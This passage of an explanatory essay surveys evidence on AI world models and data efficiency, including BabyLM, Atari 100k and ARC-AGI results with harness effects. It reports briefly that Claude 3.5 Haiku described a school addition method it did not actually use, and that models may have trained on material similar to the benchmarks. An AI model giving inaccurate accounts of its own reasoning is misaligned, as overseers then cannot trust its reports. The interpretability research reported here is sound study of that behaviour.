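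A simpler reason for the failure is that the simulator computed the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so a network could predict them perfectly without representing force. The training rewarded describing orbits, as Kepler did, and the network may have learned only to do that. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, treats the cause as an open question. Vafa and colleagues point out that an earlier network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. That suggests a change of method can succeed where more data doesn't, although people supplied much of the physics in that case.

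### Adding one way and explaining another

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the answer was about 92, while another used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to the paper, the model learns to describe its reasoning by imitating people's explanations, but its way of adding comes from the training algorithm's adjustments. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

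The model's unusual way of adding seems to be more than a memorised trick for sums. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 also become active when the model predicts the year in an academic citation. For example, if a journal's yearly volumes began in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Still, work cited by Vafa and colleagues describes networks trained on arithmetic and Othello as containing a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that together usually give the right answer.

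Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2025 that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which a network computes the same thing several times in unconnected ways. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network could do something meaningful, such as opening the skull's mouth, but in the other network it mostly distorted the picture. The researchers suspect that large models have the same flaw and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things. If so, scale might hide the flaw without removing it. But their evidence comes from tiny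 networks that each draw one image, and the shared representations inside Claude show that ordinary training can produce less fractured representations than these.

### Do these results apply to the largest models?

The taxi and orbit networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights and were trained only on moves or coordinates. Commercial models are also trained on physics textbooks, which state Newton's law. It is therefore risky to conclude from the small networks that GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model has no grasp of gravity.

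Two small tests on general language models suggest the same conclusion. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave such models puzzles about who sits where among three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues depending on which set it had seen, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on the "same place" measure. In the 2025 study, researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and ten of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models' estimates of the rest were mostly poor, though all three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. Both tests used models that are now old, and neither had people do the same tasks.

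However, one finding suggests that representations become more unified as models get larger. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and counted how many of the same features became active in each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

Partial world models would explain both sets of results. Training changes a network only in ways that improve its predictions. A network trained to predict legal Othello moves learns a representation of the board that is good enough for that task, and one trained only on shortest routes learns what it needs to predict shortest routes. People write about France in so many contexts that a language model benefits from a single representation of France that many parts of the network can use. A model might therefore have a good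 world model for one subject and a collection of rules of thumb for another, which would produce the uneven performance that critics describe.

This view partly supports both sides of the argument about scale. If varied data produce better world models, more data should help as long as it covers new situations. But getting enough variety may take a very large amount of data. The random-wandering network trained on about a million moves for every intersection on its map and still failed the "same place" test half the time. A new taxi driver would need far fewer trips to learn that two routes lead to the same corner.

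## How much more data do machines need than people?

The new taxi driver's advantage could mean two things. A person may need less data to become competent, or may need fewer examples to learn something new once competent. For a language model, the first is the data it needs in training and the second is the examples it needs within a session. People debating AI often confuse the two, although a model could be thousands of times worse than a person on the first and about equal on the second.

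### Words heard and words read

Frank (2023) estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much talk surrounds them. Reading two or three books a week adds, by his estimate, roughly 10 million words a year.

Frank compared these totals with those for models such as GPT-3, which he says was trained on 500 billion tokens of text. Training sets have since grown, and *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, puts them at tens of trillions of tokens for leading models. The table uses Frank's estimates for people, assumes 20 trillion tokens for a recent model, and counts a token as three quarters of a word.

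| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3 read | A recent model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little | 6 million | 60,000 times as much | 2.5 million times |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 6,000 times | 250,000 times |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 13,000 times | 500,000 times |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 900 times | 38,000 times |

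Language models train on somewhere between a thousand and a few million times as many words as a person takes in, depending on the person and the model. The popular figures are single points in this range. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At two to seven million words a year, that comes to 200–600 billion words, which is consistent with the size of GPT-3's training set but too small for a recent model's.

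The ratio also overstates how inefficient the models are. Developers may train a model on far more text than it needs to match a child. The text also covers subjects a five-year-old doesn't know, such as law, chemistry and programming, in many languages. A better experiment would train a model on about as many words as a child encounters and measure what it learns.

### Training on a child's budget of words

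The BabyLM Challenge has run this experiment as a competition since 2023. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition. The organisers set a limit of 100 million words, rounded up from an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. A smaller track allowed 10 million. The organisers supplied the text, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children.

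The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The winner in 2023, ELC-BERT, got 85% right. Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text, got 84%. The best entry on this test was about three points behind people.

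ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 on the overall score, by 0.74 to 0.71, but that win depends on how the organisers weighted the tests. A fifth of the score came from a test of whether models prefer grammatical rules to surface patterns. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 on it and Llama 2 scored 0.26, a difference that added 0.04 to ELC-BERT's overall lead, more than the whole lead. Llama 2 did better on tests of language understanding, by 0.84 to 0.78, although ELC-BERT had extra training on each of those tests and Llama 2 was only given examples in its context window.

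ELC-BERT also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of at least 45 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 340 years to read that many. The competition limited the amount of text a model could train on but not the number of times it could go through that text. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn.

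In 2024 the winning model in the BabyLM Challenge scored 86.1% on BLiMP, a grammar test, within 2.5 points of people. But the best model scored 58.4% on a new test of basic world knowledge, where guessing scores 50% (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). The organisers suggest that the training text may not contain this knowledge, or that current designs learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and their properties. They also found that entries trained with more computing power did better on the same amount of data.

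From 2025 the BabyLM organisers allowed at most ten passes over the training text, or a billion words in total. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers retrained the 2024 winner under this limit, and that no entry in the 100-million-word track matched it. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, more than four points above the best new entry. A limit on training therefore seems hard to overcome with a better design, at least within a year.

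The 2026 edition keeps the ten-pass limit and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to the organisers' page at BabyLM. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word track as it stood on 8 September. The paper's own model led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, and the best rival had 41.80. An AI research system did the work behind the model, from reading the literature to running the experiments. The ten listed models scored 67–73% on BLiMP, a grammar test. On a test of physical common sense they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing scores 37.5. Training on about as many words as a young child hears thus gave the models a fair amount of grammar but almost no grasp of how objects behave.

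Some of the recent gains also draw on data outside the budget. *Qwenfant* (2026), an entry in the multilingual track, beat its baseline by 11 points, partly by training on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The small model stayed within the limit, but the large model had been trained on far more text. Children get similar help from adults who simplify their speech, so the method is fair, though it makes the result weaker evidence that models can learn from little data on their own.

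### Two hours of Atari

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can count the hours of practice. In 2015 a team at DeepMind published an agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen images and the score. It practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours. The agent reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 games, with roughly 500 times as much practice.

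Researchers later created a test, Atari 100k, that allows an agent only 100,000 decisions per game. Each decision lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play. They usually score a game as

$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the tester's score. A result of 100% matches the tester. The table gives the results over the test's 26 games.

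| Agent | Median game | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 14% | 44% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 109% | 194% |
| BBF (2023) | 92% | 225% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 129% | 243% |

The mean scores are high because agents scored many times higher than the tester on a few games that reward fast reactions. The median scores are more informative, and in two years they rose from far below the level of a person with equal practice to about that level. This is the clearest case of researchers closing a data gap between machines and people.

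EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts what will happen after each move, and uses it to plan ahead. BBF, which has no such model, uses a much larger network, periodically resets part of it to keep it from getting stuck on its early experience, and trains it eight times for every decision. The 2015 agent trained once every four decisions, so BBF did 32 times as much training on the same amount of play. BBF's success came partly from new ideas and partly from scale, since a bigger network and more computation substituted for more data. In BabyLM, repeated passes over the text also substituted for more data.

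Atari 100k is still a lenient test. Its designers picked 26 games that existing methods could already learn, which left out hard games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Researchers have also tuned their methods on the same games for years, and that tuning doesn't count towards the two hours of play.

The gap is much wider in complicated games. AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself, according to *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025. The post generously assumes that a professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That equals 23 years of continuous play, and AlphaStar played over 2,500 times as much. With a more realistic 10,000 hours of practice,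 the ratio is about 50,000. However, AlphaStar dates from 2019, and its designers were aiming for top-level play without limiting practice.

### Why a long task teaches so little

Atari agents see their score change every few seconds. An agent that works on a program for hours may get only one mark at the end, and the amount it can learn from that mark has a strict limit. Information theory measures how much an outcome tells an observer who already knew its chances. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

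$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, and less at any other probability. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, an attempt yields 0.47 bits on average, and if it succeeds 1% of the time, 0.08 bits. Agents therefore learn least from tasks that are far too hard or too easy for them.

Pre-training gives feedback on every token. Suppose a model needs 2 bits on average to correct its guess about the next token, a figure chosen only for illustration. A text of 1,000 tokens then supplies about 2,000 bits. An agent might write 100,000 tokens in one long attempt and get at most one bit of feedback, so collecting 2,000 bits would take at least 2,000 attempts and 200 million tokens. Second Thoughts points out that an agent whose tasks last a month gets about one bit of feedback per month of work.

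The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect, because many of the bits in a text concern trivial matters, such as whether the writer chose "big" or "large", while the bit from a task records whether the work was any good. A little information can also have a large effect if the model already tries the right approach some of the time, since twenty bits are enough to pick out one option from a million. Reinforcement learning on language models probably works as well as it does because pre-training has already supplied most of the options.

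The limit also applies only to the final mark. An attempt produces much other information, such as error messages and the results of experiments, and a person who fails at something usually learns from how it went wrong. EfficientZero uses some of this information by learning from its predictions of each frame as well as from the score. Developers can also mark a task in parts, so that 20 checks give up to 20 bits, but somebody has to write the checks, and a large project doesn't always divide neatly. Second Thoughts points out that a programmer who finishes one part of a project often understands the rest of it better, and that this learning disappears if a separate agent does each part and then discards its memory.

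### Could evolution have done the training?

The most common defence of machines is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair count of human training data would include our ancestors' experience. Frank lists this first among his possible explanations, and cites research suggesting that infants have some built-in knowledge of objects, events and other people.

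This explanation is limited because what evolution passes on has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or less than 800 megabytes. Second Thoughts gives an outside estimate of 1.8 trillion weights for GPT-4, which at 16 bits each could store over 4,000 times as much. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so even if the whole genome described nothing else, it would have one bit for every 16,000 of them.

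The genome therefore can't contain anything like the detailed knowledge that pre-training puts into a model's weights. It could contain a good design for a learner, with rules for how connections change, what to pay attention to and how to wire the main parts together. Such a design is closer to training code than to a trained network. A short set of instructions can still produce a lot of useful behaviour. A foal, whose genome is no bigger than ours, can stand and walk within hours of birth.

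The argument about new ideas depends partly on whether evolution gave people mainly knowledge or mainly a better way of learning. Developers could replace knowledge with training data, as they arguably have. If people mainly have a better way of learning, more data would make up for the lack of it only very inefficiently, and engineers would have to find something comparable. The size of the genome favours the second possibility, though it doesn't exclude a few megabytes of well-chosen starting knowledge that makes everything else easier to learn.

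Sutskever counters that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. "Quickly" needs some qualification, since a pupil who has 150 hours of mathematics lessons a year for 12 years spends 1,800 hours on them. That is still little practice compared with a model's training set.

People also bring a lot of general knowledge to a new subject. In 2018 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like anything familiar. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than 20 when the researchers removed such cues. Much of what looks like fast learning in a new game is thus knowledge from elsewhere. Even so, 20 minutes is far less than the days of play that early Atari agents needed, although the games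 were different. The experiment also can't show how much of this knowledge people were born with and how much they learned.

### What children see

Another defence is that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 80 trillion bytes. By this measure, a small child has had somewhat more data than a large language model.

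Raw bytes are a poor measure of useful data, though. Most of what the eye receives changes little from one second to the next, while consecutive sentences usually contain different information. Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be essential for it. Sight probably matters more for the knowledge of objects that BabyLM models lack.

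BabyLM has tried adding pictures, without much success. In 2024 participants could use as many images as they liked alongside 100 million words. Only three teams entered that track, and none beat the organisers' models. The best of those models averaged 65.2 on the text tests, about the same as the 64.8 of the best baseline trained on text alone. The one entry in 2025 also fell short. Either pictures add little to language learning or current methods use them poorly. Captioned photographs are also very different from a child's view of a room in which things move and can be picked up.

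Frank's last explanation is that children learn from people who respond to them. In 2025 the organisers let a larger language model give feedback on what the small one wrote. The best entry of this kind averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' baseline, so there is little sign yet that interaction closes the gap. The explanation could still be right, because a parent's response is much richer than a teacher model's score for a story.

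### Learning within a session

Defenders of language models can also compare pre-training to evolution and childhood, as Patel did. On that view, the fair test is how many examples an adult and a trained model each need to learn the same new thing.

The best evidence that a model can learn a language from as little material as a person comes from Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences into the context window of its model Gemini 1.5, and reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

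Researchers at the University of Amsterdam later found that nearly all the benefit models got from such a book came from its example sentences with translations, and almost none from its explanations of the grammar. A person can learn a rule from one clear explanation, so a model that needs the examples may be learning in a different way, even when it scores about the same.

A model can learn efficiently from examples in context only after very inefficient training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models with examples in context, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't learn from them reliably. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. On Frank's highest estimates, that is at least as much language as an avid reader takes in over a lifetime.

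This may be worthwhile for a company, which pays for the training once and can spread the cost over many users. It works less well where the training data don't exist. The forum post on AlphaStar gives the example of psychotherapy, where very few sessions are recorded because of privacy. If a model needs thousands of times as many sessions as a trainee therapist, nobody can supply them. The model would have to rely on what it learned from other text and on whatever examples fit into its context window.

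Whether that is enough depends on whether in-context learning can teach a model something new. Second Thoughts suggests that examples in the prompt probably mostly help a model recall ideas it met in training, because models of the time did poorly on ARC-AGI puzzles. The Kalamang result is some evidence against this, because the model can't have remembered much of the language, though it had read a great deal about other languages and how they work. A stricter test would use rules that are new to the model but that a person can find from two or three examples.

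## What happened to ARC-AGI, the test of learning from few examples?

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must find from a handful of examples. For about five years people did far better on the test than any machine, and critics often cited it as evidence that AI was missing something. AI systems have since nearly mastered it and a harder second version. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version under one set of test conditions and 62.7% under another.

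### Chollet's definition of intelligence

AI researchers usually compare people and machines by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of it for a system that learns badly. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula averages this ratio over many tasks:

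$\frac{GD}{P + E}$

Here $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the test situations differ from those the system has practised. $P$ is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it started with, and $E$ is the experience it needed to learn the task. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat every human player and still score close to zero, because its $E$ is very large.

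Not everyone accepts that this definition captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical concern that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead.

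### One puzzle, and why memory shouldn't help

One of the public puzzles shows several pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is identical except that some black cells have turned yellow. The solver has to notice that the yellow cells are the ones the green lines completely enclose, then colour a new grid by the same rule, getting every cell right.

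Chollet wanted a test that solvers couldn't pass from memory, so each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private. A few examples are also too little data for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. Since nearly everyone has that knowledge, $P$ should be about the same for all solvers, and differences in score should reflect differences in learning.

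### ARC-AGI-1, from 20% to near saturation

The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score by any method was still about 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the test's second version. People did much better, averaging about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles in a 2024 New York University study.

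Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run larger contests. The best eligible score that year was 53.5%, an advance that came from test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on the examples in each puzzle before answering. In December a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. TBPN Digest (2026), a second-hand summary of remarks by Knoop, gives the cost as roughly $2,000 per task.

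By 2026 the leading reasoning models scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, as Beger and colleagues note. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the test's third version, reports that the newest models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Those models had presumably read a great deal about ARC, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. So neither pre-training nor exposure to the puzzles was enough by itself, and the large gains came from methods that do more computation after receiving the question.

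### ARC-AGI-2 and the falling cost of an answer

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. It keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, so people need about five minutes on average, up from 30 seconds. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people and reports that every puzzle is solvable, though a typical person doesn't solve them all. The human panel averaged 60% at $17 per task, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per task, according to eWeek.

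Leading models still scored about 3% in May 2025. By the end of that year, the best contest entry had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. The top verified commercial model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6% and $2.20 per task, according to Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026*. By July 2026, commercial models had passed 90%.

Small systems followed within months. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December that four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The best, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%. It ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

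Cost matters because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. AlexNot, a program with no neural network, is an extreme example. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger ran it on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It scored only 13.33% but cost $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of what the 2025 contest winner cost. The comparison is loose because the winner scored its 24% on private puzzles.

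### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block move, bump it into something, and work out what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models.

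The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, it earns

$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$

of the credit for that level, with a small bonus for beating people. Twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more: the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, finishing only the first three levels at human speed earns 29%, slightly more than finishing all six in twice as many actions.

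This scoring rule makes blind search a bad strategy, since every wasted move costs credit. Thinking between moves is free, however long it takes.

When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A system would earn about that much by finishing the easy first level of six games at human speed and failing everything else. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. ARC Prize published Astra's results on 3 September.

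### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize runs models in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and a model carries forward from one move to the next only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

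ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The weights were the same in both, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around them. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to keep rediscovering what it had already understood.

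TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights a run with OpenAI's reasoning setting at "none". Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. That run probably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit may come from keeping the history of the game.

More reasoning effort didn't always help in the Standard harness, either. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the highest. The highest setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 for the whole test, compared with $49,791 with reasoning off. A model that works out a game quickly needs fewer turns, which may explain the lower cost.

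TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit, though. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which, as TNW itself points out, compares two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI had already compared the same model under different settings in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled its score. Tripling 7.8%, or even the 13.3% that Sol got on the easier public games, still gives a score far below 99.9%, so Astra's result required both a better model and a memory.

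The December results show the same pattern in other models. All scores in the table are for the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
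| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | — |

The adapter column is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a product can do, since the product comes with its memory features. The Standard column is fairer for comparing companies' models. ARC Prize also believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

The adapter seems the better test of whether a system learns as efficiently as a person, because the people who set the human baseline remembered what they had seen and didn't have to rebuild their understanding from notes before each move. But a system that needs good notes to stay on track, and often fails to take them, has a weakness that would matter in any job too long for its context window.

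### Harnesses that contain the answer

The adapter also differs from software built specifically for these games. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. These results show that the model could read the grid and carry out a good strategy when the harness supplied one, but that the strategy didn't transfer to the other game.

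In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan its moves. They reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models. They used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better score, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. ARC Prize excludes public-game scores from its official results. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

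Astra did something similar to the physicist's method without being told to. Its notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. These notes and programs are something like explicit world models, and Astra built them within a single game.

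### What "human level" means in these scores

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize's staff had expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need much more exploration than people do. They now say that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

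ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game could be solved by some people, not by everyone. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Many games had six or more finishers. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who got stuck don't count. A system that matches the baseline therefore does better than a randomly chosen tester, who would sometimes fail.

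Counting actions may also favor the models slightly. The human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they were paid to finish games but not to finish them in few moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort. A model can write thousands of words before each move without lowering its score.

Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game and its best adapter run about $340, compared with $13 to $18 for people. Both runs also cost more than the $10,000 limit per test run that TBPN Digest reported in March. The models are still about 20 to 35 times as expensive as people, although the price of a correct answer on earlier versions of the test fell quickly once systems could solve them at all.

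### Had the models practised on similar puzzles?

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still deny that they show efficient learning. Developers can prepare for the private puzzles without seeing them, by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles and then training it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so that few private ones would differ much from those the model had practised on. In Chollet's formula, all that practice belongs in $P$, and the test was designed on the assumption that $P$ is small.

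Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it. Their main published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's instructions never mention ARC or give the colours the numbers stand for. But Gemini's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the standard ARC colours.

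The slip shows that Gemini had been trained on ARC material and recognised the format. It doesn't show how much this raised the score, because the colour code appears in many public articles and programs, and a model could have learned it without practising any puzzles. The contests are clearer evidence that practice raises scores. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 by generating artificial puzzles to train a model with 4 billion weights. In 2026 a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public contest leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, above the previous year's winning score.

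ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The designers also deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. They tested pairs of games for similarity, and treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both could be much shorter than two separate programs.

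Even so, developers could train a model on huge numbers of artificial games. The contest for small systems shows how far specialised preparation can go. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes its conditions: open models, no internet connection, one graphics processor and nine hours. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, more than GPT-6 Astra's Standard score on a different set of private games. Few people would call Tufa's entry more generally intelligent than Astra. A high score shows general learning ability only if the system wasn't built for the test. ARC Prize tries to keep systems built for the test off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what a company trained its model on.

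### A gap that closed faster than its designers expected

The record partly supports the sceptics. A 10,000-fold increase in scale improved scores on ARC-AGI-1 only slightly, and scores on the first two versions became high only after developers changed how models work on a question and, quite possibly, trained them on many similar questions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models' reasoning, unlike people's, remains tied to subjects on which developers have supplied knowledge and a way to check answers.

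Astra's results came months after that argument and count against it. The games had no stated goal, and the designers made the private ones as different from the public ones as they could, yet scores rose from 0.5% to nearly the maximum in under six months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took about 16 months from its release to pass 90%, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 took more than five years. Unless OpenAI trained Astra heavily on similar games, Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games from less experience than most people needed. ARC is no longer good evidence that AI can't learn efficiently from a few examples.

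The result covers only one part of sample efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions taken within a game, which correspond to $E$, but not the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model beforehand. Astra also doesn't keep what it learns for the next attempt unless someone gives it its notes.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't call it AGI. Chollet reviewed the post setting out this view before publication. The foundation defines general AI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and it points out that these games are small and predictable and always have a fixed goal. It had already warned in March that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after the fact. That month its website also said that scaling alone "will not produce general intelligence".

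Critics who see moving goalposts also have a point. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and it builds a new test whenever systems close the gap on the old one. No score on a single version could therefore refute the claim that a gap remains, though the claim would become less interesting if systems kept closing each new gap within months.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which the foundation calls the invention gap. The strength of the first three versions was that ordinary people could do the tasks and machines couldn't. A test of invention may lose that strength, since most people would also struggle to produce a new idea on demand.

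## Would more scale be enough?

A 10,000-fold increase in scale did little to solve ARC-AGI-1, but more scale did solve other problems that looked just as hard. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models of the same basic design but different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got about half of two-digit additions right. The largest, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got practically all of them right. It also got about 80% of three-digit additions right, although the researchers found fewer than 1% of those sums in its training text.

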